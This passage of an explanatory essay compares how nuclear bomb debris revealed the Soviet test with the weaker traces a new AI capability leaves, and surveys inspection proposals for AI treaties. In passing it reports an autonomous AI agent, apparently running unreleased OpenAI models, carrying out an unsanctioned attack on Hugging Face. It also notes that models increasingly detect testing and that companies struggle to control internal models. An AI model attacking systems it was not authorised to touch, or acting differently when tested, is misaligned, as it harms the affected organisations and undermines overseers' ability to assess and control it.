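Bomb debris also remains detectable for decades. *Nuclear forensics using gamma-ray spectroscopy* (2016) describes measurements of debris from the first American test, made about seventy years after the explosion. The debris still gave off gamma rays from plutonium-239 and from caesium-137, a fission product with a half-life of about 30 years. Roughly a fifth of the caesium-137 remained. The physicists used these measurements to estimate the bomb's yield to the right order of magnitude, even though they ignored fission in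 the tamper.

Any competent laboratory with a sample of bomb debris can repeat the analysis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes this repeatability as a critical feature of arms control. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards, but there is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI before it happens.

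The table compares the debris with traces that a new AI model might leave.

| Trace | Involuntary? | Reaches outsiders abroad? | Hard to mistake? | Dates the capability? | Reveals the design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb debris in 1949 | Yes | Yes | Yes, after analysis | To within days | Materials only |
| Public release | No | Yes | Yes | Latest possible date | Very little |
| Open weights | No | Yes | Yes | Roughly | Structure, but not training |
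| Answers from a paid service | No | Usually | Mostly | Roughly | Very little |
| Power use during training | Yes | Rarely | No | Dates the run only | No |
| Use in a cyber operation | Sometimes | Yes | Partly | Latest possible date | Very little |
| Publication and hiring | Partly | Often | No | Very roughly | Sometimes |

### Models that outsiders can use

Outsiders can test a model once a company releases it, but the company chooses which model to release and when. The release date shows only that the capability existed by then, and the public version may be weaker than the original. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A foreign analyst who tested only the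 public version could have underestimated Astra.

Outsiders can learn more if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone with enough chips can then run the model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company, which hosts AI models and data, ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines to investigate an attack in July 2026. An analyst with the weights can count a model's parameters, see how its parts connect and test it in private for months, which reveals more about the model than the chemists learned about the structure of the Soviet bomb.

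But the weights do not record how much text the developer used or how many earlier attempts failed, so the analyst can only partly reconstruct the training. Weights also do not decay, but the analyst can still date a model roughly by asking it about recent news. If it correctly describes events up to March and the developer released it in August, its training ended between those months. If the developer left recent news out of the training data, the range would be wider.

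A company that sells access to a model but keeps the weights can see outsiders' test questions, refuse to answer them, or change the model. Hugging Face first tried commercial services, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. An analyst who mistook such a refusal for inability would underestimate the model.

Test scores could still reveal that a developer had hidden something. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers a treaty that limits both computing and research. If a model's scores improved more than those limits should allow, inspectors would have reason to suspect a violation.

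Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does not think such scores could settle the matter. Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities from what went into it, and models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Inspectors also cannot test a model they have no access to.

### Traces that developers do not choose to leave

A developer cannot train a large model without using electricity, just as Kurchatov could not run his reactor without producing heat. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a data centre's typical load as high and almost constant day and night. But a foreign government would need the electricity company's help to see this pattern. Refrigerated buildings, telephone exchanges, some factories and cryptocurrency mines also have steady loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of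 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each.

Even a complete record of power use would not show whether a training run had worked, because a failed run can use as much electricity as a successful one. A bomb that fails to explode, by contrast, does not spread fission products through the upper air.

The attack on Hugging Face produced the closest thing yet to involuntary debris. The company's staff used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and concluded that an autonomous AI agent, which acts without step-by-step human direction, had carried out the whole attack. They did not know which model the agent used. It could have been a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model without any.

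Five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the models were unreleased. Hugging Face therefore had a detailed record of an unreleased model at work but could not tell whose it was, or even that it was new. The company published its account within days of finding the intruder, and investigators might have worked this out with more time.

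Attribution was easier in 1949, when officials could rule out every other country in the area. In 2026 several companies had capable models, and anyone with enough chips could run an open-weight one.

The attack also showed only that the capability existed by then, and it may have existed earlier. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that expert assessments and standard cybersecurity tests had already given reason to expect leading models could carry out such an attack. A government cannot rely on such accidents for surveillance, because a developer can train and test a model without attacking another company.

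Publication and hiring provide weaker clues. Scher thinks thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the leading models. That is few enough for an intelligence agency to notice if many of them stopped publishing and moved to the same organisation. But companies already keep methods secret for commercial reasons, and researchers change jobs for better pay. Heavy hiring also does not show that a project has succeeded. These clues will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research, because a developer can copy an AI system without recruiting anyone.

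### A capable model kept for internal use

A company can test a model on its own computers, where outsiders cannot see the results. According to Mills, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI that are far more powerful than the companies' public ones. The companies have struggled to control these models in internal tests, and people there are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

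In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it was heavily using an unreleased model, "Model 2", for coding, AI agent work and generating data. It had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Without insiders, company reports or access to the company's systems, a foreign government would have much less to go on. It could estimate the computing power of the company's data centres, then subtract what customers use, much as AFOAT-1 subtracted other countries' krypton-85 from the total in the air:

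Internal computing = total computing − customers' computing

This subtraction magnifies errors too. If analysts underestimate customers' share of the computing by a tenth, at 72 per cent instead of 80, they will put internal use at 28 per cent instead of 20, which is 40 per cent too high. Even with the right figure, they could not tell whether the company was training a new model, running failed experiments or using a powerful model to write software.

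A model's results are better evidence. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's AI model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Mathematicians anywhere can check the proof, and nobody solves such a problem by luck. But the proof alone does not show how much the mathematician contributed, how many attempts failed or when a model first became capable of it. Anthropic also chose to make the proof public, and a government hiding a model could keep its proofs secret.

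Companies' statements need the same scepticism as any other source, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect a loss of control over AI from public information, extends this even to their safety disclosures. When OpenAI described Astra's capabilities in September 2026, both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had reason to make their models sound powerful to investors and safe to governments.

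New capabilities at the American companies are probably easy to detect. Reporters could find more than two dozen people willing to talk, and Anthropic publishes risk reports. Companies also have a commercial reason to let outsiders benefit from their best models. Mills describes one proposal to keep the most capable models inside the companies but give customers access through products for business, science and mathematics. Foreign analysts could at least test those products. A secret government laboratory would not need customers, so outsiders might have only its chips, buildings and recruitment to study.

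### The lack of a test day

Soviet leaders learned almost at once that their bomb worked. According to Invention & Technology, as soon as it exploded, Beria telephoned an observer elsewhere on the site who had attended American tests in 1946 and asked whether the explosion looked like the American ones. The observer said it did, and Beria called Stalin, who already knew.

OpenAI took longer to decide what Astra could do. By 14 August 2026 it was slowing the model's release because it could not rule out "critical" cybersecurity capabilities, a threshold set by the company itself. Five days later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) still described the risks as potentially critical. On 1 September OpenAI said the model had reached the threshold. Outsiders could not tell from these statements whether the model had improved in those eighteen days or the company had only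 become more certain of its judgement.

In its risk report on Model 2, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. If a developer's own tests cannot measure a gain, a foreign government has little chance of determining from outside when it occurred.

The date also depends on the standard that analysts choose. Suppose successive models' success rate on some task rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a year, along an S-shaped logistic curve:

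ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = −2.2 + 0.37t

Here p is the success rate as a fraction and t is the time in months. The models reach 20 per cent after about two months, 50 per cent after six and 80 per cent after nearly ten. Analysts with the same complete data could therefore disagree by more than seven months about when the capability arrived. Gordin complained that "having the bomb" could mean several different things in the atomic forecasts, and this complaint applies even more strongly to AI.

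Progress is not always so smooth, and a single new model can bring a large jump. Anthropic reported a larger improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year than from Mythos to Model 2. Governments could also agree to watch for a particular achievement, such as the first attack that an AI agent carries out by itself. That would give them a date, but one success does not show that a model is reliable or cheap enough to use widely. Similarly, the first Soviet explosion did not mean that the Soviet Union had a usable stockpile.

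### What inspectors could check with consent

Researchers who study arms control have mostly looked for evidence that governments could agree to provide. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that uranium enrichment centrifuges scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance. He found "no obvious analogues for AI" and focused instead on chips, which are easier to track than algorithms or data. Under his proposal, states would declare where their chips were, the chips would keep logs that are hard to alter without detection, and inspectors would check that the logging worked.

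In his history of nuclear inspections, Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a declared site under the International Atomic Energy Agency's full inspections. But before 1991 Iraq came close to a bomb, partly through secret work in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The agency then gained wider powers to look for undeclared work. Baker knows of no major failure in states that have accepted these powers, though few states have tested them.

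*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker wrote with four colleagues in 2025, proposes six sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. To check a declared training run, inspectors could repeat parts of it on computers that both sides trust. They could also compare all the declared work with the total estimated from sensor readings. If the readings indicated 100 days of work at full capacity and the declared runs accounted for only 70, the owner would have to explain the other 30.

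In some ways these records would be better evidence than debris. Inspectors could learn when a training run took place, how much computing it used and which model it produced before anyone used the model, whereas the Americans had to wait for the explosion. But Baker and his colleagues think cheats could get around the chip and sensor methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

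*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off their chips if inspectors could not be sure that the chips were doing only permitted work. Inspectors would then check that the chips stayed off. This check should be much easier than verifying what a running chip is computing, but the shutdown would be expensive for the owner and therefore hard to negotiate.

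Hidden chips are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips, because so few companies make them, and could monitor the sites they know about. But Epoch AI has traced only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to identify many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They could not rule out a site with the capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government were actively hiding it. Even the lower figure is about five times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3.

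Research needs even fewer chips. Scher cites Barnett's finding that developers could have produced around half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more computing capacity. If it used monitored chips for this, inspectors might notice an unfamiliar method in the training code. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of detecting projects that use only hidden chips.

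The inspection proposals all depend on a government's consent, which the United States did not need in 1949. The modern network for detecting nuclear tests, with about 300 sensor stations, also detected all six of North Korea's known tests without its help. National intelligence is the only one of the six sources of evidence for AI that Baker and his colleagues say may be feasible for one state acting alone. Other governments could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a sign of cheating, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, but the refusal would not show them what the state had built.
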